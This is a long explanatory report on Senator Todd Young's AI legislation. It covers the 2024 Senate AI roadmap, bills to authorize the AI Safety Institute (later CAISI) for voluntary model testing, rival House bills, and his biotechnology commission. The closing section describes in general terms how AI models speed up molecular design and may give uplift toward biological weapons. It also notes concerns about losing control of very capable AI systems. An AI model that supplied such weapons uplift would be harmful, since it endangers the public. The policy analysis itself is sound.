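# Senator Todd Young on AI legislation, the US AI Safety Institute and the security of emerging technology

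## Todd Young's position in the Senate and the 2024 AI roadmap

Todd Young is a Republican senator from Indiana and one of the members of Congress most involved in legislation on artificial intelligence (AI). He entered the Senate in 2017, after six years in the House of Representatives, and won re-election in 2022. He sits on the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which handles many of the Senate's technology bills, and on the Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies. He also chairs the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), an advisory body that Congress created. From 1995 to 2000 he served in the Marine Corps, where he trained as an intelligence officer and led the intelligence department of a squadron that flew unmanned aircraft.

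Young's main work in technology policy before AI was the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises semiconductor manufacturing in the United States and provides for more federal research. He wrote it with Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Democratic majority leader. In ChinaTalk's *Sen. Young on Tech Legislation (AI, Chips, Chevron, Civil Service)*, an interview recorded in July 2024, Young recalled that the two had started years earlier with a research bill, the Endless Frontier Act, which became the science half of the law. Schumer brought him in again when the Senate took up AI in 2023.

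### How a bill moves, and what authorizing means

A senator introduces a bill, and the Senate refers it to the committee that covers its subject. The committee can amend the bill and send it to the full Senate, or ignore it, as happens to most bills. On the floor, 60 of the 100 senators normally have to agree to end debate, so a bill needs some support from both parties. The House must then pass the same text and the president must sign it. If a bill is unfinished when the two-year Congress ends, it lapses and its sponsors must introduce a new one. Senators who cannot get floor time often try to attach their measure to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, because it nearly always passes.

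Several of Young's bills would authorize a body or programme, meaning establish it in statute. A president or an agency can set up an office by administrative decision, and a successor can close it the same way, but the executive branch alone cannot abolish an office that Congress has authorized. Congress funds these offices separately, through spending bills, and may vote less money than it planned in the authorizing law. It did so with the research half of the CHIPS and Science Act. Young told ChinaTalk that Democrats had mostly supported the funding and Republicans had been more sceptical.

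The most important agency here is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST develops measurement methods and writes technical standards. It does not regulate companies, and firms can legally ignore its voluntary standards. In 2023 the government set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST to test AI systems and develop standards for them.

### The working group and its closed forums

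Schumer announced his plans for AI legislation in June 2023 and argued that ordinary committee hearings would not be enough. He formed a working group with Young and two other senators, the Republican Mike Rounds of South Dakota and the Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. They held three briefings for senators that summer, one of them classified, and then nine "AI Insight Forums" between 13 September and 6 December.

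At the forums, invited experts argued with one another while the four senators moderated. Any senator or relevant staff member could listen, but the press and public could not. At a hearing, by contrast, senators question witnesses in public, sometimes under oath. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group counted more than 150 participating experts and later published their names with links to written statements. The subjects included elections, copyright, jobs and national security. Young and Schumer jointly led the session on privacy, according to *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (Schumer, 2023).

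The eighth forum covered what the organisers called doomsday scenarios. Schumer opened it by giving each of the seventeen participants thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)", the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, would end in catastrophe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who attended, told Miller (2023, *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*) that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. Only two senators besides the hosts attended any of the session.

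Objections to the format began before the first forum. In June 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, wrote to Schumer that Congress should do this work in the open and put any risks it found on the public record. The Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that "tech billionaires" were lobbying behind closed doors and that senators would have no chance to ask them hard questions. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called the executives' advice self-serving. Young called the criticism "unhelpful" and asked, "Who do they think should be on the list who's not on the list?" Rounds added that the guests competed with one another and held different views.

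Young gave a fuller defence in a statement for VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed-door*. He wrote that the forums would let senators explore many subjects in depth while the committees stayed in charge of any legislation. That answers a worry about who writes the law, but not Warren's point about accountability. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had advised the Biden White House, gave VentureBeat a more balanced view of the trade-off, saying that people speak more directly in private but nobody can hold them to what they said.

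In November 2023, Young said the forums had produced less disagreement than he expected about the role of government and the protection of workers. The Hill reported that he also predicted senators would compromise less once "television cameras are turned on". If he was right, the privacy of the forums helped produce the agreement, and that agreement might not last in committee.

The attendance figures partly support the critics of the guest list. Of the 22 people announced for the first forum, twelve were founders or current or former heads of technology companies, and three led labour unions. Miller counted 127 attendees across the first seven forums, thirteen of them from unions. The ninth, on national security, had 21 participants, including two from civil liberties groups and one union president; most of the others came from technology and defence. The eighth was more mixed, with Russell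 and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio attending alongside people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

### What the roadmap recommends

The group published its conclusions on 15 May 2024 as *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, generally called the roadmap. The policy report contains no legislative text. It has about twenty pages of recommendations, most of them addressed to Senate committees, followed by a list of forum participants.

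The best-known recommendation of the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group was that Congress should reach, as soon as possible, "at least $32 billion per year for (non-defense) AI innovation". The senators took the figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent commission led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, which had reported in 2021. They wanted the money to cover research across many agencies, the unfunded parts of the CHIPS and Science Act, and NIST's work on AI testing, including the AI Safety Institute. Defence spending on AI would be additional. Two months later, Young conceded to ChinaTalk that it was "a lot of money" and that members needed more clarity about what it would buy. He defended it as spending on fundamental research, a public good that even Milton Friedman had accepted as a task for government.

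On safety, the four senators encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards". They asked committees to consider risk rules based on what an AI system can do, rather than how much computing power went into it or what it is used for, and to update those rules as research advanced. Where no test could yet measure a capability directly, committees should look for indirect measures. The senators came closest to regulation when they asked committees to work out "what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation", accepting that compulsory testing before release might sometimes be justified.

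The roadmap treats AGI similarly. The senators noted that experts do not agree on a definition or threshold, and asked committees to define the term, estimate how likely AGI is and how large its risks would be, and then base a policy on that analysis.

The national security chapter proposes a test, modelled on the Energy Department's rules for nuclear secrets, for when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. The senators also wanted committees to decide when, if ever, export controls should apply to powerful AI systems, and to study security mechanisms built into advanced chips. They wrote that AI could increase the risk from bioweapons and referred committees to the recommendations of the NSCEB, the commission that Young chairs. Elsewhere they proposed defence funding for safeguards against dangerous synthetic pathogens.

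The group took firm positions on a few issues, supporting a comprehensive federal privacy law and asking Congress to pass a specific bill on shared research computing. In most other entries, it asked committees to "consider", "explore" or "review" an issue. These issues included liability for harm, transparency rules, the use of copyrighted training data and the choice between open and closed models.

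### The critics and the senators' answer

IBM's chief executive praised the roadmap, as did the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), which called it an important step towards responsible development. Civil rights and consumer organisations were mostly dismissive, and *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collects their statements. Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, objected that a year of closed-door meetings had produced a text without corporate accountability. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the forums a stalling tactic and warned that the $32 billion could strengthen the companies that already own the computing infrastructure. The law professor Spencer Overton found the word "bias" only three times in the roadmap, twice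 in the appendix. Within a week, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and 52 other organisations and advocates issued a rival "shadow report" (EPIC, 2024).

The critics were right that the roadmap imposed no binding rules on companies. Stronger proposals already existed, such as the one Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal made in September 2023 for AI developers to register with an independent oversight board. Schumer and Young had explained their approach before publication, though their explanations concerned method more than substance. Schumer said the week before publication that the aim was targeted bills on particular issues, not one comprehensive plan, according to FedScoop. Young told an audience in January 2024 that the Senate would probably produce several AI bills, because colleagues had already written good ones and the group wanted to "complement their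 efforts" (The Washington Times, 2024). After publication Schumer called in the committee chairs and urged them to send bills to the floor.

The roadmap's effect therefore depended on the bills that followed it, and the committee route was slow. The AI Now directors had warned in May 2024 that time to legislate was running out, and the research-computing bill that the senators had endorsed by name did not become law before that Congress ended.

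### Young's own position and the joint text

Two Republican and two Democratic senators signed the roadmap, which does not record who asked for what. Young's signature is good evidence that he could accept the roadmap as a whole, but much weaker evidence of his views on any single sentence, because a bipartisan compromise will contain things that each senator would not have written alone. Comparing the roadmap with what Young said when he spoke only for himself is a better test of his views.

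Young's position on how much to regulate AI matches the roadmap's. In the summer of 2023 he said on a podcast that he expected no sweeping AI law and that agencies mainly needed the staff and resources to apply existing laws, as the law firm Akin noted in *All Eyes on Senate AI Forums* (2023). After the first forum he wanted Congress to find the gaps in current law without overregulating, according to his office's *Young, Colleagues Host First “AI Insight Forum” with Tech Leaders* (2023). He later told the venture capital firm a16z that his colleagues had left the forums convinced of the need to regulate, but with a "light touch approach". The roadmap likewise starts from existing law and adds requirements case by case.

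Young also calls for more expertise in government. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended the Chevron doctrine, under which courts had deferred to agencies' reading of vague statutes. Young supported the change but told ChinaTalk that it carried a risk with a technology that moves this fast, because Congress would now have to fill in details it used to leave to agencies. He wanted more flexible hiring and pay so that agencies could recruit AI specialists, who would tell Congress where the law fell short.

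Young's statements also reflect the concern about biology. In *‘You want your senators to read books’* (2023), Roll Call asked him whether he shared Elon Musk's view of AI as a "civilizational risk". He said this was accurate for "certain narrow use cases", giving the example of a malicious actor who uses AI and DNA synthesisers to create a pathogen that could kill millions or billions of people. He called that "a genuine risk" and said that existing laws would deal with most of the others.

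The roadmap does not quite fit with Young's own earlier statement on regulation. The day after the first forum, he said on television that Congress should "focus on use case and assess the need to regulate accordingly" (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young Joins CNBC’s Squawk Box to Discuss AI Insight Forum*, 2023). Eight months later he signed the roadmap, which named classification by use case as one option but recommended rules based on capabilities instead. Perhaps the forums changed his mind, or perhaps he gave way to a colleague. He may also have seen no conflict, since the roadmap's chapter on high-risk uses covers applications one at a time. His signature doesn't show which explanation is right. Similarly, the AGI passage shows that Young was willing to have committees study the question, but little about how likely he thinks AGI is.

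### Roadmap ideas in later bills

Bills are somewhat better evidence, since a senator chooses which ones to sponsor. Three of Young's take up subjects from the roadmap. (His largest AI bill of 2024, the Future of AI Innovation Act, concerns the AI Safety Institute.)

The clearest case is the CREATE AI Act, which the roadmap recommended that Congress pass. It would authorize the National AI Research Resource, a shared facility that gives university researchers, students and others computing power, data and software they could not afford alone. ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource* reports that the National Science Foundation started the resource as a pilot in 2024 after an executive order by President Biden, so for now it lacks a permanent basis in law. Under the bill, a programme office would oversee research security and could charge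 for access, with a free tier.

The Commerce Committee approved the bill in 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. Young, Heinrich, Rounds and the New Jersey Democrat Cory Booker reintroduced it on 29 April 2026, this time with Young as lead sponsor. As of mid-2026, the last action listed by BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, was the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee on the day it was reintroduced.

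Young's argument for the bill starts with China. The United States "cannot cede leadership in AI development", he said in his office's release, *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026), though he also mentioned reducing risks and advancing safety. In the same release, Daniel Colson, a supporter of the bill from the advocacy group AI Policy Network, made the safety case in more detail. He argued that the resource would let independent scientists evaluate AI models and would support research on preventing loss of control over very capable systems.

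The AI Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act, which Young sponsored with the Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz, matches a roadmap entry almost word for word. The working group had suggested a campaign, similar to those on digital literacy, to inform Americans about the benefits, risks and prevalence of AI and to teach them to use and recognise it. In a statement published by Giant FM, an Indiana broadcaster, Young welcomed the Commerce Committee's approval of the bill in 2024 and presented it as a way to raise awareness and "boost public trust in AI". The bill did not become law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

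The AI DATA Act of June 2026, which concerns statistics on AI and jobs, is less closely tied to the roadmap. The senators who wrote the roadmap had spoken well of an earlier bill to have the Bureau of Labor Statistics track the effects of automation. In March 2026, Young and eight other senators asked the Labor Department, the Bureau and the Census Bureau for better data, according to Government Executive's *Fed agencies told to track AI’s impact on the workforce* (2026). Young's office named him first when it announced the AI DATA Act, but the text of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act* (2026) lists the Arizona Democrat Mark Kelly as sponsor, with Young and his Indiana colleague Jim Banks as cosponsors. Kelly's office traced the bill to his own AI plan, not to the Senate roadmap.

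The bill works mainly by authorization in the sense described above. Some of the government's most important labour surveys have no explicit basis in statute, and Kelly (2026) calls them "vulnerable" for that reason in *The Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency (AI DATA) Act of 2026*. The bill would require the Labor Department to run a monthly survey of job openings, hiring and layoffs, a survey of how people spend their time, and long-term studies that follow the same individuals, with a new group every ten years. Each would have to collect enough detail to show the effects of technologies such as AI. The Census Bureau would add questions about AI to its regular business survey and publish the answers quarterly, and the Labor and Commerce Departments would report every year on AI and the workforce. Those last two duties would expire after ten years. The bill places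 no duty on AI developers.

The Senate referred the AI DATA Act to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. That bill and the CREATE AI Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Young would then have to reintroduce them in a Senate under Democratic control. The new majority is already debating how to put guardrails around AI, according to the Associated Press article *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

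## The Future of AI Innovation Act and the AI Safety Institute

The Future of AI Innovation Act, Young's main attempt to write AI testing into law, grew out of an older partnership with Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State. Their FUTURE of AI Act of 2020 created the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts who make recommendations to the government. Congress established the committee through that year's defence bill, and the two senators later tried that route again. Some provisions of the larger Future of AI Innovation Act came from the panel's reports, as Senator Todd Young's office (2026) noted in *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*.

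The Future of AI Innovation Act would authorize the AI Safety Institute in law. The Commerce Department set up the institute in November 2023, after President Biden's executive order on AI, without a vote in Congress. This let the department start work quickly, but it also meant that any later Commerce secretary could rename the institute, change its task or close it. Authorization by Congress would remove that risk.

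### The bill of April 2024

Cantwell, who then chaired the Commerce Committee, introduced the bill as S. 4178 on 18 April 2024, with Young as her main Republican partner. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) contains the original text and the committee's later rewrite.

The original bill gave the institute twenty functions. Its staff would research how to measure the safety, security and capabilities of AI systems, and run regular evaluations with outside partners. These could include red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The institute would also write guidelines on tracking harm caused by AI, documenting models and datasets, protecting privacy and labelling AI-generated content. It would have its own director, who could accept gifts from private donors.

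Under the Future of AI Innovation Act, the institute would assess AI systems using public information or information that companies chose to provide. Its standards would be voluntary, and the bill gave NIST's director no new enforcement authority.

A separate programme would create testbeds with the Energy Department's national laboratories, which have supercomputers and staff cleared for secret work. The laboratories and NIST would give priority to security risks, including AI that can carry out cyberattacks by itself and AI that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They could use classified facilities where necessary. Testing would be voluntary for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Another testbed would use AI to find new materials for manufacturing.

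The rest of the bill was mostly about promoting AI:

- **Prizes.** Federal agencies would fund competitions on problems such as chip design, energy efficiency, ship propulsion and the detection of fentanyl at the border. "Safety and controls" for AI was one possible subject among many.
- **Data.** The White House science office would choose 20 public datasets for the government to create or improve, favouring data that private companies were unlikely to pay for.
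- **Allies.** The government would seek a coalition with like-minded countries on common AI standards, including safety standards.
- **Regulatory barriers.** The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, would report on federal rules that impede AI innovation.

In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI*, Young said voluntary standards would help innovation "while accounting for potential risks". He wanted AI to develop "in a manner that reflects our democratic values".

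### The committee's rewrite

Two days before the committee voted, more than 45 companies, industry groups and AI safety organisations urged it to make the institute permanent. They argued that the United States would otherwise cede leadership to countries already developing AI tests and standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. They also quoted the institute's reasoning that "safety breeds trust", and that trust leads people to adopt AI. With that argument, businesses and safety advocates could support the same bill for different reasons.

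The committee approved the bill on 31 July 2024, after Cantwell and Young had replaced the whole text with a substitute that cut the institute's functions from twenty to seven. The substitute dropped the research on measuring safety; the guidelines on privacy, model documentation and tracking harm; the post of director; and the power to accept gifts. It extended the voluntary test programme to AI agents and robots, but no longer mentioned tests for bias or public reports of the findings.

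The substitute gave companies more protection by letting them decide which of the material they submitted was confidential and barring the government from releasing that material under freedom of information law. It also replaced "safe" with "reliable and secure" in the April text's call for guidelines on the development and use of AI.

Senators then added their own provisions. The *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, traces several of them. Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, added a provision excluding China from the coalition until it met its World Trade Organization commitments. Young added a foundation that could raise private money for NIST. Ted Cruz of Texas, then the committee's senior Republican, added two provisions that help explain his opposition.

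### Cruz's objections and the 2024 defence bill

One of Cruz's amendments ordered the president to stop federal agencies from promoting a list of ideas about race and sex. These included the ideas that developers should design AI to prevent "disparate impacts", meaning unequal effects on different groups, and that agencies should check training data against their own view of bias or misinformation. The other amendment would require temporary fellows, who work for an agency without being government employees, to certify that they were not performing tasks reserved for officials. Inspectors general would audit each year who was paying the fellows.

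The amendments suggest a worry that officials would use AI guidance to impose social policy and that outside funders would gain influence over the government's work. Cruz may have had other reasons. A more general objection to such bodies is that voluntary standards can become compulsory in practice, for example when customers or courts begin to expect them. The sponsors took some account of that risk by asking the Comptroller General to consider how voluntary standards affect competition.

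They mainly replied that the institute could not force anyone to do anything. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who sponsored the bill, presented it as a way to make sure the government "helps, rather than hinders" technology. The Future of Life Institute criticised the amendments, warning that the ban on equity policies could block useful research and that the rules on fellows could deter the experts the testbeds would need.

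The committee had accepted both of Cruz's amendments, but he still did not support the bill. The sponsors hoped to attach it to the NDAA at the end of 2024, but it was left out after Cruz and a few other Senate Republicans resisted, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*. Cantwell reported the bill to the full Senate on 18 December, which made it eligible for a floor vote. Only about two weeks of the Congress remained, and the bill lapsed in January 2025.

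### The renaming and the bill of 2026

In 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios described the change as part of the administration's move away from AI safety and towards rapid growth. Lutnick could rename the institute without Congress because S. 4178, which would have put the old name in law, had not been enacted.

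Young and Cantwell reintroduced their bill on 26 February 2026 as S. 3952, this time with Young as lead sponsor. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) adopts the center's new name, with "Artificial Intelligence" spelled out. Young's office said the bill reflected Trump's AI Action Plan and the "pro-innovation rebranding" of the center. In his statement, Young now wanted AI to reflect "American values" and no longer mentioned risks. Cantwell still spoke of using AI "in a safe and secure manner".

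The center's stated mission hardly changed from the 2024 substitute. It would still help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI, but its list of functions grew from seven to seventeen. Some of the additions are economic, such as a list of occupations for AI training. Others would have the center study safeguards against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological or nuclear threats, and prepare a toolkit for responding to cyberattacks that involve AI. The prize competitions could now cover interpretability (research into how a model produces its answers) and methods to prevent misuse. The bill gave the center more work on risk even though Young had become more cautious in his public language about it.

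The new bill omits two of the 2024 amendments: Cruz's ban on equity policies and Young's own proposal for a foundation. It keeps the audits of fellows and the restrictions on China.

Every version of the bill would let NIST hire up to 30 technical specialists under special rules, instead of 15, and would extend that power to the end of 2035. None sets a budget for the center. Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that supports the bill, said Britain's equivalent had ten times the staff and funding. Its statement appears in *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), a collection published by Senator Todd Young's office.

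### How the bill would work in practice

Suppose a company has finished but not yet released a model that could help attackers break into computer networks. Under S. 3952, the center could ask for access and offer to test the model. Because the bill lists offensive cyber capability among its priorities, NIST and the Energy Department could examine the model at a national laboratory, in a classified facility if necessary. The center could then help the company fix weaknesses in its safeguards.

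The bill would not oblige the company to submit the model, disclose trade secrets or follow the center's advice, and it contains no penalty for refusing. If the company refused, the center could work from public information and examine the model after release, when attackers might have it too.

Suppose instead that the company agrees, and the test shows that the model can break into well-defended networks. The center could urge the company to wait, but the bill gives it no power to delay the release. The center might also struggle to warn the rest of the government, because only the company and NIST could see material that the company had provided and marked as confidential. Read literally, that rule would exclude even the Energy Department, whose laboratories would be running the test. The center could share combined data that did not identify companies, but this would be little help in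 a warning about one model. The bill's text leaves unclear whether the center's own test results would count as the company's confidential material.

The Future of Life Institute criticised the same confidentiality rule in the 2024 bill and proposed an exception for national security. It accepted that companies need some assurance that the information they volunteer will not become public.

### The complaint that the bill is too weak

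The Future of Life Institute's larger objection was that a body that depends on companies' cooperation will probably struggle to do its job. It wanted the government to run its own tests instead of mainly "supporting" and "coordinating" tests by others. It also thought that 30 specialists were far too few. The example above supports the objection about relying on cooperation, because a company would have less reason to volunteer the more it had to hide.

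The best defense of the bill's voluntary approach is that a permanent body with skilled staff is useful even without compulsory powers. Methods for testing advanced AI are still developing, and Congress could not sensibly require a test that nobody knows how to run. It could add duties later. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported the 2026 bill on roughly those terms, asking Congress to pass it and then legislate on AI's effects on workers and families. But this defense depends on Congress returning to the subject, and it has not yet passed even the voluntary version.

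Cantwell has since moved closer to the critics. In October 2026 she published principles for a law under which NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, and the government and outside groups would test those models continuously. Independent auditors would check compliance, and developers would have to report safety incidents. An aide said that enforcement could include civil or criminal penalties, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). These principles go well beyond the bill she sponsored with Young eight months earlier.

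Roll Call reported that Cruz wanted a federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws and a role for "independent judges" in AI safety, so he is not simply hostile to testing.

### The rival House bills

House members have written their own versions. H.R. 9497, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024, proposed a center with a more safety-focused mission than the one in the Senate substitute, but included no testbeds. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican.

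| | S. 3952 (Senate, 2026) | H.R. 9497 (House, 2024) | AI Security and Innovation Act (House, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability | Center for AI Security and Innovation |
| Budget authorized | None stated | $10 million for fiscal 2025 | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2032 |
| Specialist hires | Up to 30 | Up to 15 | Up to 15 |
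| Expiry | None for the center; testbeds end after 7 years | 6 years | 5 years |
| Company information | Confidential material stays with the company and NIST | Governments may not use it to regulate the company | Publication needs consent; governments may not use it to regulate the company |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) is more specific about dangerous models. Companies could sign voluntary agreements for classified tests of cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The director could publish evaluations and send assessments directly to the National Security Council, which advises the president. In the hacking-model example, the center would therefore have a clearer way to alert the White House. But no federal, state or local authority could regulate an activity using the information a company had provided about it. The Future of Life Institute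 called a similar rule in the 2024 House bill "highly risky" because it could prevent officials from acting on an urgent problem.

Obernolte himself called $20 million a year "insufficient". He proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it and said the right figure was not yet clear.

Even if Young's bill does not become law, parts of it could pass in a larger House package, alongside rules he did not propose. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft in June 2026 that would require audits of frontier developers and suspend many state AI laws for three years. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) also contains sections on testbeds, foreign coalitions, public data and prize competitions under almost the same headings as S. 3952. Several of the duties it gives CAISI match those in the Senate bill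 nearly word for word.

### The executive order of June 2026

While Congress debated the center, a June 2026 executive order assigned classified model testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and other agencies. The order also called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). S. 3952 would instead place its classified testbeds under NIST and the Energy Department. The bill would not stop the NSA from testing models, so both systems could operate at once, and Congress or the president would have to decide how to divide the work.

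A later president can withdraw the order, a weakness it shares with the original AI Safety Institute. The government also has stronger powers than those in either the order or the bill. Lawfare reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. A company that refused a test under Young's bill would face no penalty from the center, but it could face action under other laws.

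S. 3952 was still a proposal when Roll Call described it in October 2026. Like Young's other pending bills, it has until 3 January 2027 to pass. Cantwell may then return as chair of the Commerce Committee and would have to choose between reviving the voluntary bill and pursuing her stricter framework.

### What the bill texts show about Young

These texts show which powers Young was willing to put into law, and the 2026 bill is the best guide because he led it. Every version, under both a Democratic and a Republican president, includes voluntary testing, more technical specialists, work on cyber and biological threats, and a search for regulatory barriers. Young probably supports all four, though he may also have kept them because they could attract votes from both parties.

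The texts give less clear evidence of what he would do with more votes. The roadmap he signed in May 2024 left open the possibility of compulsory testing before release, but the bill he had sponsored a month earlier did not provide for it. He may prefer voluntary testing, or he may have judged that nothing stronger could pass. Similarly, the change from "democratic" to "American" values could reflect a change of mind or the need to win over a Republican administration that had already dropped "safety" from the institute's name.

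## The biotechnology commission and Young's statements on AI and biology

Every version of Young's AI testing bill includes work on biological threats, and since 2022 he has also worked on them through the NSCEB, the biotechnology commission he chairs. Congress created the commission in the defence bill for fiscal 2022 and placed it in the legislative branch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025). Its task was to review advances in biotechnology, meaning the design and engineering of living systems, and their implications for national security.

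The commission has eleven members, chosen by leading members of both parties in Congress. Four sit in Congress: Young, Republican Stephanie Bice of Oklahoma, and Democrats Alex Padilla and Ro Khanna of California. The other seven come from industry, universities, and the defence and intelligence agencies. They include vice chair Michelle Rozo and Eric Schmidt, who earlier led the AI commission whose $32 billion figure the Senate roadmap adopted.

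Between April 2023 and February 2025 the commissioners and their staff consulted more than 1,800 people from over 30 countries. They visited laboratories, factories, farms and military bases, read classified material, and paid the National Academies for a study of how biotechnology is combining with AI and automation. They published NSCEB's *Interim Report* (2023), and by April 2024 they had issued short papers on the risks of AI in biology and the policy options, which the National Academies' *Workshop Background Reading* (2024) reprinted.

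The commission can recommend laws and help members of Congress draft them, but it cannot regulate anyone or fund a programme. By law it dissolves in October 2026, eighteen months after publishing its final report, unless Congress has extended its term. The bills based on its work remain before Congress whether or not the commission continues.

### The argument about China

That final report, NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, appeared in April 2025. It argues that China has treated biotechnology as a priority for twenty years and may soon overtake the United States, which has about three years to respond. In a joint letter at the front, Young and Rozo wrote that the commission had thought the United States was still ahead a little over a year earlier, but now saw it falling behind in key areas. The report is not quite consistent on this, since later chapters still describe a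 slipping American lead.

The commission expects China to repeat in biotechnology what it did in other industries, where Chinese firms acquired foreign technology, legally or by theft, and expanded with state support until other countries depended on them. The Chinese government can then cut off supplies. The commission's main example is WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that makes ingredients for many Western medicines. In a 2024 industry survey, 79 percent of American biopharmaceutical companies relied on it or on other contractors based in China for some of their manufacturing. The commission also cites China's growing share of the most-cited papers in synthetic biology, which rose from 13 percent in 2010 to 60 percent in 2023, while the American share fell from 45 percent to 7 percent.

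These figures are good evidence of dependence and of Chinese progress in one field, but weaker evidence of what Beijing would do with its position. On that question, the commission relies on the precedent of China's decision in late 2024 to cut off American access to gallium and germanium, and on imagined scenarios, such as China withholding a cancer cure during a crisis over Taiwan. BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* objected that the commission treats biotechnology as zero-sum, with plans both to slow China and to speed up America. That is mostly fair, though the commission also wants to work with China "where prudent" on standards for preventing accidents and misuse.

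The commission's main recommendation is that the government spend "a minimum of $15 billion over the next five years" to attract more private investment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Position on National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Final Report* (2025), which endorsed the plan, counts 49 recommendations. The largest include a coordination office in the White House, an investment fund for start-ups run by a manager from outside government, and six biotechnology centres in the national laboratories. The commission also wants at least $5 billion over five years for research to make biology "predictably engineerable". To slow China, it would restrict American investment in some Chinese biotechnology and stop national security contractors from using certain Chinese suppliers.

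### How AI and biology meet

AI matters to this plan because it lets scientists design biological molecules as well as study them. A model is trained on data about the sequences of DNA and proteins, the shapes of proteins, and what each one does. It learns the patterns in this data, much as a chatbot learns the patterns of written language. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 protein structures and then predicted hundreds of millions more, according to *Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues from Harvard's Belfer Center.

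Other models suggest new molecules that might perform a function a scientist specifies, such as attaching to a particular protein in a tumour. A company then makes the DNA that encodes the best candidates, which now costs about ten cents per unit of DNA, compared with about four dollars in the early 2000s. The laboratory uses the DNA to produce the molecules and tests whether they work. In an automated laboratory, robots do much of this testing, and in a "cloud lab" a scientist can order the tests from anywhere. The results become new training data, and the cycle starts again. General-purpose chatbots can help throughout by explaining research papers and suggesting why an experiment failed.

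The same steps work whether the aim is good or bad. Many medicines work by fitting a protein as a key fits a lock. A model that can find a molecule to block a harmful protein might also find one that blocks a protein the body needs. Predictions of how a virus could evade the immune system would help vaccine developers prepare, but could also help someone trying to cause an outbreak.

Specialists have become more worried about this in the past two years. In a 2024 experiment, the research organisation RAND found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without chatbots. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out that this result is out of date because RAND tested models from 2023. In a 2026 experiment, novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The tasks were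 questions and coding problems, so the experiment did not show that the novices could have made anything.

AI companies have changed their assessments too. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical or biological weapons. The company also found it harder than before to rule out that the models could help experts develop new ones. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) concludes that language models can now give meaningful guidance throughout the engineering of a pathogen.

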